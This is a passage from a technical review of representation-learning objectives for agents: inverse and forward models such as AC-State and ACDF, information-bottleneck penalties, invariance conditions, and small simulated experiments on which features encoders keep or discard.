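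The second encoder is less robust than the first. If the light sticks, the first encoder works as before, but the second encoder's output no longer changes as it did in training. When the agent switches the lamp at random, the match is statistically independent of the light. A representation can therefore share no mutual information with an irrelevant feature and still change whenever that feature does. The example requires an exogenous feature that behaves with perfect regularity, such as a looping video rather than a passer-by.

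Nor does the theorem cover observations that never occur in the data, such as the repainted wall.

### How far ahead the loss must look

Levine and colleagues found an error in the second half of the proof. Its last step assumes that the agent can reach every state from any other in exactly D steps, but the stated assumption is only that the agent never needs more than D steps. The difference matters because the head receives k, the number of steps. To predict the first action, it therefore never has to distinguish two end states that the agent never reaches from the same start in the same number of steps.

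A hub with two loops illustrates this. The long loop runs from the hub through P, then Q, and back, and the short one runs through R and back. The agent has a choice only at the hub. The longest trips, such as the one from P to R, take three steps, so D is 3.

| Steps after leaving the hub | Possible positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | P, R |
| 2 | Q, hub |
| 3 | hub, P, R |
| 4 | hub, P, Q, R |

Four is the smallest number of steps after which the agent could be at either Q or R. With a horizon of three, an encoder can merge them without raising the loss, because k alone determines which of the two the agent is at. But the agent controls which one it reaches after four steps, since it must take the short loop first to be at Q and the long loop first to be at R.

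Levine and colleagues define the witness distance between two states as the smallest k for which some starting state leads to both in exactly k steps. From that starting state, the agent must take different first actions to reach the two states in k steps. If one first action could lead to both, the agent could reach both from the next state in k − 1 steps, and the witness distance would be smaller. A loss that spans k steps therefore separates the two states.

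They prove that a witness distance is either infinite or at most

2D² + D

For a D of 3, a developer who knows nothing else about the environment needs a horizon of 21 steps instead of 3. The hub needs only four, but a bound that covers every environment must grow at least as fast as D². Levine and colleagues construct environments from two loops of prime length in which AC-State fails for every horizon up to roughly D²/2. The smallest one they simulated has loops of three and five steps, which gives a D of 4. In 50 runs at each setting, AC-State never found a correct encoder with a horizon of six or less. With a horizon of seven and the most data, it found the smallest correct encoder in 96% of runs.

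These failures are rarer than the formula may suggest, and Levine and colleagues call them edge cases "in some sense". If the agent can stay put in at least one state, a horizon of D is enough. From that state, it can reach any two destinations in the same number of steps by waiting before it leaves for the nearer one. Many robots meet this condition because they can stand still, but an aircraft or a car in moving traffic does not.

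Repeating frames in the recorded data to simulate a "stay" action freezes the background as well as the robot. Levine and colleagues give an example with an exogenous bit that flips at every step. Once some frames are repeated, the bit shows whether an odd or even number of real steps has passed, which helps to infer the action. The encoder with the lowest loss then keeps the bit, so repeating frames makes the representation depend on an irrelevant feature.

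### Periodic environments and the forward loss

An environment is periodic if the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps greater than one. In a periodic environment, some pairs of states have an infinite witness distance, so no horizon is long enough to separate them. The six rooms without the "stay" action are periodic, but the resulting merge was harmless in that case.

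In one harmful case, a hub leads to two corridors, left and right, each with two cells. The agent chooses a corridor, passes through both cells and returns to the hub after three steps, when it can choose again. To infer the agent's first action from a later position, it is enough to know the corridor, so AC-State merges the two cells of each corridor. The merged representation does not show whether the next step leads to the second cell or back to the hub, so a planner that uses it cannot tell when the agent will next have a choice.

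Levine and colleagues repair this with a forward model, which predicts the next representation from the present one and the action. Their method, ACDF, uses the longer horizon and adds the forward model's loss:

L_ACDF = −log q(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k) − log g(f(x_{t+1}) | f(x_t), a_t)

Here g is the probability that the forward model assigns to the next representation. Both terms are averages over the data, with k ranging up to the largest finite witness distance or an upper bound on it. The forward term is zero only if the current representation and the action fully determine the next representation. This condition fails for the merged corridors but holds for the six rooms merged in opposite pairs, because "forward" always leads to the next pair.

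Neither the forward term nor the inverse term is enough alone. The inverse term rules out the collapse described earlier, in which an encoder with a constant output makes the forward loss zero. In the example of the hub with P, Q and R, both Q and R always lead to the hub, so merging them also leaves the forward loss at zero, and only a longer horizon separates them.

Levine and colleagues prove that every encoder that minimises the ACDF loss gives a valid controllable state, meaning that the actions do not affect how the rest of the world evolves. They assume finitely many observations, data that cover every possible transition, and a data-collecting policy that ignores the exogenous state. They also exclude exogenous states that occur only at the start of a recording.

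With the forward term, an encoder that keeps random flicker cannot reach the minimum loss, because its next output is not perfectly predictable. An encoder can keep a looping video and reach the minimum if each frame determines the next, because the video is then perfectly predictable. For that kind of distractor, the guarantee still depends on choosing the smallest encoder.

In a test with neural networks and images of nine mazes, only one of which contained the agent, AC-State and ACDF both succeeded in all 20 runs. When Levine and colleagues changed the mazes so that movement was periodic, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19. The forward loss makes training harder in one respect, because the forward model has to predict the encoder's output while the encoder is still changing.

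### Rewards that depend on what the agent cannot control

An agent that recovers the controllable state perfectly may still be unable to do its task. Lamb and colleagues give the example of an arm beside a red block and a blue one. The blocks' positions and weights are part of the controllable state, but their colours are not, so a task such as fetching the red block may be impossible with this representation alone.

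Rakelly and colleagues prove the general point. They call an objective sufficient if every representation that maximises it keeps enough information to learn the best policy. More exactly, whenever the representation merges two states, every action must have the same long-run value in both. They write the inverse objective as

I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t)

where Z is the representation and A the action. This is the amount that the later representation tells about the action beyond what the present one does. Training an inverse model aims to increase it.

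The counterexample has two situations that call for different actions. The first action leads to a reward only in one situation, and the second only in the other. All the outcomes look different, so an inverse model can infer the action even if the encoder merges the two situations. An encoder that merges them maximises the objective, but an agent that uses it must choose the same action in both. The agent therefore earns 0.5 on average, while the best policy earns 1.0.

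For tasks that end as soon as the agent receives a reward, Lamb and colleagues suggest adding a loss for predicting the reward. Rakelly and colleagues show that this remedy is not enough in general. In their example, the two situations have the same immediate reward and differ only in later rewards, so the encoder can merge them and still predict the immediate reward perfectly. Similarly, a driver stopped at a light gains or loses nothing at that moment, and the colour matters only once the car moves.

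The same paper proves that a different objective, forward information, is sufficient for every reward that depends on the state:

I(Z′; Z, A) = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A)

Here Z′ is the next representation, and the objective is for the current representation and the action to provide as much information about it as possible. Rakelly and colleagues show that a representation that meets this objective also contains as much information about future rewards as the full state does, so it cannot merge states in which an action has different values. Minimising a forward loss lowers only the second term on the right. The first term rules out collapse, because a constant encoder would reduce it to zero.

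The objective that provides this guarantee makes the representation less robust, because it keeps a predictable film on a television as well as a predictable traffic light. It may drop noise that is redrawn at every step. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would work for every possible reward. If so, a developer who wants to discard the film has to specify something about the task, either by using rewards or by assuming that only controllable things matter.

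The results on AC-State and Rakelly's counterexample are therefore compatible. Lamb and colleagues claim only that the controllable state is enough when the reward depends on nothing else. The falling fruit in Rakelly's test game violates that condition, as the section on small worlds describes.

### Unstable directions in continuous systems

Most robots have positions and speeds that vary continuously, so the theorems about finite states do not apply to them. For linear systems, a result from October 2026 covers part of the gap. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, study systems of the form

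x_{t+1} = A x_t + B a_t

where x_t now stands for the physical state and the matrices A and B describe how it evolves and how actions push it. In an unstable direction, a small deviation grows unless the controller corrects it, as with a pole balanced upright. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is a model that learns by predicting its own next representation instead of the next image, usually with an added term to prevent collapse.

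A system with two numbers shows what can go wrong. Let

u′ = 1.2u + a and v′ = 0.5v + a

An encoder that keeps only v can predict its own next output exactly, because that output is half the present value plus the action. With suitable data and scaling, the representation also has the spread that an anti-collapse term requires, so both losses are at their minimum. But a controller that receives only v cannot detect drift in u, and without correction a deviation of 1 in u grows to about 38 in 20 steps. Toso and colleagues prove that a representation trained with the standard objective can lose every unstable direction in this way. They also prove that a controller can stabilise the system from the representation only if the representation keeps all of those directions.

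Their remedy is endpoint inverse dynamics. A head receives the representations at the start and end of a stretch of H steps and must reconstruct all H actions, with the loss

L = (1/H) Σᵢ ‖âᵢ − aᵢ‖²

where âᵢ is the reconstruction of action aᵢ. Suppose the encoder and head are linear up to a constant, the actions in the data vary freely enough, and the loss reaches exactly zero. Then the encoder loses no direction in which the agent can move the state within H steps. If it did lose one, two different action sequences from the same start would produce the same pair of representations, and the head could not be right about both.

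In the two-number system, a horizon of one is too short because the action is v′ − 0.5v, so an encoder that keeps only v still allows the action to be reconstructed perfectly. With two steps, the agent can move u and v independently, and the head can recover two arbitrary actions only if the encoder keeps both u and v.

This also shows the main limit of the theorem. If each action has m components, the head has to recover mH numbers, which is possible only if the state and the representation each have at least mH dimensions. A point robot in a plane has two position coordinates, two velocity components and a two-component action. With the three-step horizon that Toso and colleagues used in their experiments, the head would have to recover six numbers from the actions' effect on four state variables, so exact reconstruction is impossible even under linear dynamics.

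A second theorem shows that, under further conditions on the system, the directions in which actions move the final state the most converge to the unstable directions as the horizon H grows. In the example, independent actions of equal variance over ten steps produce a variance of about 85 in u and 1.3 in v, compared with 1 in both after one step. An encoder with limited capacity would therefore do well to keep u if it has to reconstruct the actions.

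However, the two theorems do not combine into one guarantee, because the long horizons in the second make the exact reconstruction in the first impossible. Neither theorem establishes how much information an encoder keeps when reconstruction is good but not exact, which is the case when Toso and colleagues use the loss in practice.

The method was tested on nonlinear tasks, including a cart balancing a pole. A standard linear controller computed from the learned model succeeded in none of ten trials when the model was trained by prediction with an anti-collapse term, and in all ten when it was trained with endpoint inverse dynamics. But planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials with the model trained by prediction, so its representation must have kept some information about the pole. The encoder also received the cart's physical measurements, not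 just images. The result is therefore good evidence that the inverse-dynamics loss improves the learned dynamics near the balance point, but weaker evidence that it preserves image information that would otherwise be lost.

For finite environments, Levine and colleagues had already considered predicting every action in a sequence from its two endpoints, hoping to avoid the forward loss. They found a counterexample with six states in which the best encoder merges two states that the same action takes to different places. Predicting more actions therefore cannot generally replace a forward model. The counterexample is consistent with the linear theorem because many action sequences in that environment share the same endpoints, which makes exact reconstruction impossible.

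For nonlinear systems with continuous states, no one has proved that these theorems' guarantees hold for a trained network. Levine and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2024, cite an earlier guarantee for linear dynamics observed through images that depend nonlinearly on the state, and describe later multi-step methods for continuous states as empirical. The theorem of Toso and colleagues guarantees that the encoder preserves directions but not that it discards anything, so an encoder that satisfies it may still encode the video playing behind the robot.

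## What is proved about information penalties

An inverse-model loss gives the encoder no reason to discard irrelevant features, but an information penalty does. The usual form of the penalty comes from the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999. Training minimises

H(y|z) + β I(z;x)

where x is the input, y the target and z the representation. The best possible head would reach a training loss of exactly H(y|z), and β is the price of each bit that the representation keeps about the input. (Some papers put β on the other term, so a large β means the opposite there.)

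Suppose an image consists of four independent random bits, one of which is the label and three of which are noise. Keeping the label bit lowers H(y|z) from 1 to 0 and adds β to the penalty, so it reduces the total loss whenever β is below 1. Keeping a noise bit also adds β but doesn't lower H(y|z). For any β between 0 and 1, the best encoder therefore keeps the label and drops the noise.

### A bound on nuisance information

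Achille and Soatto proved a general version of this. They call a representation sufficient if it loses nothing about the target, so that I(z;y) = I(x;y). For every sufficient representation z and every nuisance n,

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

The proof takes three steps:

- The encoder computes z from x alone, so z cannot tell more about the label and the nuisance together than it tells about x: I(z; y,n) ≤ I(z;x).
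- The left side splits into two parts: I(z; y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n).
- Since n is independent of y, knowing n cannot reduce what z tells about y. So I(z;y|n) is at least I(z;y), which equals I(x;y) because z is sufficient.

Substituting the second and third steps into the first gives the bound. In the four-bit example, a full copy of the image has I(z;x) = 4 and I(x;y) = 1, so it can contain at most three bits of noise, and it does contain three. For a code with the label and one noise bit, the limit is one bit. The smallest sufficient code has I(z;x) = 1, so it can contain no noise. Achille and Soatto also show that some nuisance always comes within H(y|x) of the bound. When the image determines the label, H(y|x) is zero, so no tighter bound could hold for all nuisances.

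*A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) restates the result for robots, which can decide whether to steer right without modeling how every surface reflects light. The paper states it for any representation, but the representation must be sufficient. A constant encoder, for example, has I(z;x) = 0, which would make the right side negative.

For a sufficient representation, the right side also equals I(z;x|y), the information about the image that remains in z once the label is known. If that is zero, all images with the same label produce the same distribution of z, so changing the noise bits cannot affect that distribution. This condition is stronger than independence, which did not protect the representation in the earlier example of the lamp and the light.

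However, a wall that never changes in training contributes zero bits to every encoder, so the penalty cannot favour one that ignores the wall.

### Computing the penalty

By definition, I(z;x) is the average of log p(z|x)/p(z), where p(z|x) is the distribution of representations for one image and p(z) is the distribution over all images. Calculating p(z) would require averaging over every possible image. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced it with a fixed distribution r(z), called the prior. The average then becomes

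E[log p(z|x)/r(z)] = I(z;x) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the information, whichever prior the developer chooses. The prediction term works in the same way. The ordinary training loss, the average of −log q(y|z) for a head q, is never below H(y|z). Adding the two gives a loss that a network can minimise:

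loss = average of [−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of z, and the network draws z = μ + σε, with ε standard Gaussian noise. Because the randomness is all in ε, gradients can pass through μ and σ. If the prior is a standard Gaussian too, each coordinate costs

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero penalty and carries no information about the image. Reducing σ to 0.1 makes the coordinate more precise and increases the penalty by 1.8 nats, or about 2.6 bits.

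Alemi and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, where it lowered the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the representation held less than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. The best results came with a penalty term of roughly 10 to 100 bits. At those settings, Achille and Soatto's bound would still permit about 7 to 97 bits of nuisance information. Their theorem describes the smallest sufficient code, and the best classifier may have been far from it.

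The penalty can also greatly overstate the information. For example, a code that puts cups near −3 and bowls near +3, with σ = 1, contains at most one bit. Its penalty is ½ × 9 = 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits, because both clusters are far from the center of the prior. A high penalty may therefore only reflect a badly matched prior, although a low one does guarantee low information.

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the conditional entropy bottleneck, which replaces the fixed prior with a learned distribution q(z|y) for each label. If the distribution for cups is centred on −3 and the one for bowls on +3, the penalty on the same code is zero. The penalty is then an upper bound on I(z;x|y), so encoding the label no longer adds to it.

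A developer can also limit information by allowing an encoder only K different codes, which can convey at most log₂ K bits. This bound requires no prior and no estimate of the information. The limit can be too tight, as in AC-State's maze, where 50 codes can convey at most 5.6 bits but distinguishing 68 equally likely states takes 6.1. The limit also doesn't determine what the codes represent. For example, two codes could record either the shape of an object or the colour of the wall.

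### Whether the information is well defined

An ordinary network adds no noise, which makes the penalty I(z;x) in the bottleneck objective hard to minimize by gradient descent. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proved that, for such a network with continuously varying inputs and certain common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, I(z;x) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. With a finite dataset, I(z;x) is finite but changes only when two images start or stop sharing a representation. As long as 50,000 different images have 50,000 different representations, it stays at log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits when the weights change, so its gradient is zero.

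Amjad and Geiger raise the more basic objection that mutual information does not change when an invertible function rearranges the representation. One encoder might place cups and bowls in two well-separated clusters, while another interleaves them so finely that only an intricate head could separate cups from bowls. The objective gives both encoders the same value. It also cannot distinguish two encoders that agree on every training image, even if one changes abruptly just outside the training data, as in the repainted wall example.

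Adding noise to the representation solves part of this problem. It makes the information finite, with useful gradients, and blurs finely interleaved clusters together, so the prediction term favours well-separated ones. Discrete outputs also make the information finite, but they leave it piecewise constant and, according to Amjad and Geiger, do not improve robustness. The method of Alemi and colleagues adds noise and replaces the information term with a substitute. Amjad and Geiger attribute the success of such methods to these changes, not to the bottleneck principle. They suggest that developers might do better to penalise the lack of robustness directly.

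Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, try to make the objective practical for large networks. They start from a related problem, which is that penalising the entropy of a continuous, noise-free representation rewards the network for shrinking it. Halving every coordinate lowers the entropy by one bit per coordinate, and doubling the head's weights keeps the predictions the same, so the objective can fall without limit. Adding Gaussian noise of a fixed size prevents this. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so a penalty on the variance limits the entropy. Their simplest version adds noise to the features and penalises their squared length.

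That version is closer to the variational method than it looks, because when σ is fixed at 1, Alemi's formula penalizes each coordinate by ½μ², which is a penalty on squared length. In practice, an information penalty can therefore amount to adding noise and keeping activations small. Kirsch and colleagues trained standard image classifiers this way and found the trade-off between compression and accuracy expected from the theory. They say it remains unclear whether such objectives help because of the bottleneck principle or some unrelated mechanism.

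Another dispute concerns networks trained without any penalty. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that these networks first fit the labels and then compress the input, and that the compression helps to explain why they work on new data. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reviews the evidence against this. Networks with tanh activations seemed to compress, but networks with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) did not, and still generalised well. Researchers often estimate the information by sorting activations into bins, and even moderately coarse bins can make the estimate substantially wrong.

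Westphal and colleagues propose to measure synergy instead, meaning the information that features provide only in combination. The standard example is the exclusive-or of two random bits, where neither bit alone gives any information about the result but the two together determine it. Their generalised objective showed a compression phase with all five activation functions they tried, while the original showed one only with tanh. Among image classifiers of 20 to 110 layers, those with more synergy between the image and the random cropping and flipping used in training tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance (a correlation of −0.79). But they still estimate information with bins, and the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so a theory of that gap may not apply when the relation between background and label changes.

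### Encoders that memorise

Even on new images of the same kind as the training images, a penalty on a late layer does not prevent overfitting. If the early layers are large enough to recognise every training image, the encoder can output the correct label, 0 or 1, for those images and 0 for all others. Its representation then contains at most one bit and its training loss is zero, but it is right on only half of new images. The penalty limits only the information in the encoder's output, so the earlier layers can still memorise the training set.

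Researchers had conjectured that a small I(z;x) was enough to guarantee a small gap between training and test loss. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, explain that the argument treated the encoder as fixed before anyone drew the training data, and that a counterexample by Hassan Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues refutes it for encoders that learn from those data. They prove a corrected version. With high probability, the gap is at most of the order of

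√[(I(z;x|y) + I(encoder; training set)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples. The added term measures how much the learned encoder depends on the particular examples it saw. To memorise n random binary labels, an encoder has to store about n bits, so for the memorising encoder the fraction does not shrink as n grows, and the bound promises nothing.

For an encoder trained on separate data and then frozen, the added term disappears and a small I(z;x|y) is enough to control the gap. This gives some support for applying an information penalty to a pretrained encoder before training a head on a small dataset. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling the information is one way to control the gap but is not necessary. Their theorem assumes the test data come from the training distribution, so it does not cover new backgrounds.

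Achille and Soatto propose adding noise to the weights to penalise the information they contain about the training set. The information needed to learn the true relation between images and labels levels off as the dataset grows, while the information needed to memorise the labels keeps growing. Memorising random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. In their experiments, a network could no longer fit random labels once the penalty reached about the strength the theory predicted. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise and the inputs, that limiting the information in the weights limits the information in the representation.

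They illustrated the effect with photographs of faces. They trained a classifier to recognise 40 attributes, such as hair colour and expression, and a second network to reconstruct each photograph from the classifier's representation. As the penalty rose, the reconstructions kept the person's sex, hair colour and expression, but the backgrounds and hairstyles no longer matched the originals. This is what the nuisance bound predicts, although the evidence consists of sample pictures and the backgrounds presumably had little to do with the attributes.

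Limiting the information in the weights does not ensure that the network learns the right rule, either. The limit favours rules that take few bits to store, and in Marty and colleagues' first experiment with digits, the colour shortcut had the shortest description.

### When the background predicts better than the shape

In the original example of cups and bowls, the shape and the background are identical bits in training. An encoder that keeps both therefore retains one bit, the same as an encoder that keeps only one of them, so the penalty is the same for all three encoders. The problem is worse when the images are noisy. Suppose they are so blurred that the visible shape matches the label only 90% of the time, while the background matches it 95% of the time, with independent errors. The shape then carries about 0.53 bits about the label, and the background about 0.71.

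| Encoder keeps | H(y\|z) | I(z;x) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Shape | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 90% | 90% |
| Background | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 0.17 | 1.58 | 0.96 | 95% | 50% |

The shape and the background each take one bit to encode, but the background leaves less uncertainty about the label. At any β, an encoder that keeps only the background therefore has a lower objective than one that keeps only the shape. The background-only encoder has the lowest objective of the four when β is between about 0.20 and 0.71.

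The network would fail even without the penalty. The encoder would keep both bits, but the best head would follow the background whenever the two disagree, because the background is right more often. Accuracy would therefore still drop to 50% when the background becomes random. But the encoder would still represent the shape, so a developer could train a new head on images with random backgrounds and reach 90%. Once the penalty has removed the shape, no head can do better than 50% on those images.

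The nuisance bound does not apply because the third step of its proof requires the background to be independent of the label, and here it is not. The encoder that keeps both bits is sufficient, and the formula would limit it to 1.58 − 0.83 ≈ 0.76 bits about the background, but it contains the whole bit.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, consider relevant and irrelevant features that depend on each other. They prove that if a representation contains information only about the target, so that I(z;x|y) = 0, then I(z;n|y) = 0 for every irrelevant feature n. Once the label is known, the representation gives no further information about the background. This protects only weakly against a spurious feature. In the original example without noise, an encoder that reads only the background meets the condition perfectly, because the background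 adds no information beyond the label.

An information penalty can also favor a spurious feature over a relevant one because the relevant one takes more bits to represent. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) describes a label that is the exclusive-or of two random bits, with some noise, and a spurious bit that matches the label slightly more often than the exclusive-or does. The relevant features take two bits to represent and the spurious one takes one, so the penalty adds to the spurious feature's existing advantage in accuracy.

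### Adding an invariance condition

Ahuja and colleagues propose combining the penalty with a second requirement, that a single head must be the best possible head in every training environment. This requirement comes from invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, and it needs training data from several environments, such as different rooms or hospitals.

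Suppose the background in the noisy example matches the label 97% of the time in one room and 93% in another, while the shape matches it 90% of the time in both. A head that reads the shape should be 90% confident in both rooms, but one that reads the background should be 97% confident in the first and 93% in the second, so no single head is best in both. The condition therefore excludes the encoder that keeps only the background, which the penalty alone would select. It also excludes the encoder that keeps both features, because the best weight for the background differs between the rooms.

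The invariance condition can also fail to rule out use of the background. If the shape predicts the label perfectly, a head can give some weight to the background and still classify every training image correctly in every room, so it is optimal in every room when judged by its errors. The penalty helps in this case because leaving out the background reduces the entropy without adding errors.

The combined method selects the predictor with the lowest output entropy among those that satisfy the invariance condition and make few enough errors. Ahuja and colleagues prove two results about it, both for linear models. Here, a method "succeeds" if its predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error over all environments, including unseen ones.

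- If the relevant features contain everything the image tells about the label, the penalty succeeds in classification with or without the invariance condition. Ordinary training and the invariance condition alone both fail.
- If the spurious features add information about the target, the invariance condition succeeds in regression with or without the penalty, given more than 2d suitably varied environments for d input features. Ordinary training and the penalty alone both fail.

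Only the combination succeeds in both cases; the other three methods do not. Ahuja and colleagues recommend it because a developer usually cannot tell which case applies. They expect most images labelled by people to belong to the first case, because people label the object and ignore the background. Images in which the object is blurred belong to the second case.

The classification result assumes that the relevant features at test time stay within the range seen in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without this condition, no algorithm can guarantee success when a gap separates the classes. If every cup in training is tall and every bowl is flat, many boundaries fit the data, so the data do not determine how to classify an object of medium height. Spurious features, such as the background, may take new values at test time. But they must vary in training, because the theorem assumes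 that continuous noise affects each of them. A wall that is the same in every demonstration does not meet this assumption.

For the two-bit case in which the shape always matches the label, they also prove that the penalty speeds up learning. As described earlier, ordinary gradient descent reduces its reliance on the background extremely slowly. If the background matches the label 90% of the time, then by the time the penalised classifier has reduced the background's weight to 0.1% of the shape's, ordinary training still has it at 9% or more.

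### How the combined method did in experiments

The experiments used the variance of the representation or output in place of its entropy, as Kirsch and colleagues suggest. A linear test modelled on cows and camels had a background signal 100 times as strong as the animal's. With three environments, the error rate was 42% for ordinary training, 45% for the invariance condition alone, and zero for the penalty, whether alone or combined with the invariance condition. With six environments, the error rate was 2% for the penalty alone but 43% for the combination. The theorem covers this kind of problem, so the failure must come from the approximations or from tuning two penalties at once.

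Ahuja and colleagues also tested neural networks on images. The numbers are percentages of correct answers under changed conditions:

| Test | Ordinary training | Penalty | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, clean labels | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Animals at a new camera site | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
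| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

With clean labels, the digit determines the label. The colour usually matches the label in training but is random at test time. The information penalty helps in this setting, while the invariance condition barely does, as the theorem predicts for linear models. A network trained on digits with uninformative colours reached 99.0% accuracy, but the penalty closed only about 30% of the gap to that accuracy.

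The experiment on digits with noisy labels is a larger version of the blurred cups example. Each digit has one of two labels. The digit matches the label 75% of the time, and the colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test, the colour matches the label 10% of the time, so a network that relies on colour does far worse than chance. The invariance condition brings accuracy close to the 70.4% of a network trained on uninformative colours. The information penalty alone gives 50% accuracy, which is chance, so it may have removed nearly all the information from the representation.

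The results with noisy labels depend on how the researchers chose the strength of each penalty. Following earlier work, they chose it using images from the test environment, which they describe as a limitation of all current methods on this dataset. When they used images from the training environments instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%. On images like those in training, a network that relies on the colour scores higher than one that relies on the digit, so a developer who tunes on such images will choose settings that let the network keep relying on colour. With clean labels, both ways of tuning gave about the same accuracy.

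## Experiments in small worlds where the relevant features are known

The theorems about inverse models and information penalties describe encoders that reach the minimum of a loss. They don't establish what a network learns in ordinary training, but small artificial worlds are a good place to study this. The experimenter writes the rules, and so knows which features the agent controls and which determine the correct output. If the same encoder, trained on the same data, keeps a feature under one loss and drops it under another, the difference must come from the loss.

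Experiments in such a world can't show how common a failure is, because the experimenter can make a feature as random or misleading as the failure requires, and real images may rarely contain anything like it. Pendharkar acknowledges that the miniature traffic-light study demonstrates a failure and its cause, but not how often the failure occurs in natural data.

### A dot the agent moves and a dot it does not

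Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train an encoder with a forward model and a one-step inverse model at once. The loss, averaged over the data, is

L = ‖g(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + λ ‖h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖²

where g predicts the next representation and h reconstructs the action. Both terms train the encoder. The method needs no reward labels, and the inverse term is its only protection against collapse. With a collapsed encoder, the best guess of h would be the average action, and the inverse term (without λ) would equal the variance of the actions. Any lower value requires the representation to contain some information about the action.

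As in ACDF, the forward term discourages the encoder from representing objects that move at random, but not predictable distractors. Suppose one coordinate of the representation is c times the position of an object that moves at random, with steps of variance σ². Even the best forward model has an average squared error of c²σ² in that coordinate. If the inverse model doesn't need the object, training can lower the total loss by shrinking c to zero.

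The first test used a white 64-by-64-pixel image with one coloured dot. Each action moved the dot by up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically. The encoder produced 64 numbers per image, although two are enough to describe the dot's position. After training, two principal directions accounted for essentially all the variance in the representation, and the encoder mapped a square grid of dot positions to a nearly square grid. When trained without the inverse term, the encoder mapped every position to essentially the same vector.

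Ivashkov and colleagues then varied what the agent controlled. The representation's variance lay in four directions when two dots moved independently, and in two when the dots moved together. When they added to the original world a randomly moving dot that the agent did not control, the number stayed at two, so the encoder did not encode that dot. A world with two independent dots, a linked pair and a random dot gave six directions, one for each coordinate of the action.

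Another test used a triangle that moved and turned, and varied which of these movements counted as the agent's actions. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a decoder to redraw the image from its output. When the agent controlled both position and rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle. When it controlled only position, the decoder drew a roughly round blur in the right place. With no actions, the representation collapsed. The triangle moved the same way in all three cases, so the difference must come from what the agent controlled.

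This is good evidence that the loss can remove an uncontrolled feature. But every uncontrolled feature in these worlds moved at random, which is the case where the forward term helps. In the Reacher comparison described earlier, the same method did badly when coloured rectangles moved along the edges of the image.

### Planning with the sensorimotor model

The team also used the model to plan in four simulated tasks. The planner receives an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a representation close to the goal's. The main baseline used the same encoder and forward model but prevented collapse with SIGReg, the loss term that LeWM uses. SIGReg pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction.

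The inverse-model and SIGReg versions had about the same success in moving between two rooms, controlling the Reacher arm and pushing a T-shaped block. In the fourth task, moving a cube with a gripper, the inverse-model version succeeded in 84% of trials and the SIGReg version in 59%. Training with the forward loss alone did much worse than either.

The comparison somewhat favours the inverse model. Ivashkov and colleagues chose λ separately for each task, with values from 0.1 to 30, but gave SIGReg the same weight throughout. The choice of λ matters a great deal, since 0.1 was the best value for the two rooms but left Reacher at nearly random performance. They also limited both forward models to one past frame, whereas LeWM originally used three for the block and the cube. None of the four tasks had added distractors, so the results mainly concern preventing collapse.

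In the pushing task, the inverse model's representation seemed to capture the block's orientation less well than SIGReg's. A linear probe explained 66% of the variance in orientation for the inverse model and 93% for SIGReg. A nonlinear probe narrowed the gap, explaining 88% and 99%. The agent can turn the block only by touching it, and its own movement usually reveals the action, so an encoder may reach a low one-step inverse loss without representing the block precisely. The effect isn't general, though, because both probes recovered the cube's position almost perfectly.

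### A feature that the agent needs but cannot control

Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information a later task needs, and call this "a feature rather than a bug". For some tasks, losing that information is clearly a problem. In the test game that Rakelly and colleagues used, a paddle must catch falling fruit. The paddle's movements don't affect how the fruit falls, so an inverse model can infer every movement without representing where the fruit is, even though catching the fruit requires knowing its position.

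Pendharkar isolated this problem by separately varying whether the agent controls the bit in the traffic-light task and whether the bit affects reward. When the bit is controllable, the agent's action changes it. When it is relevant, the agent earns a reward only if its action matches the bit. The background is a pattern that advances predictably. Pendharkar trained the same encoder architecture with each objective, then tested whether a linear probe could recover the bit with better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

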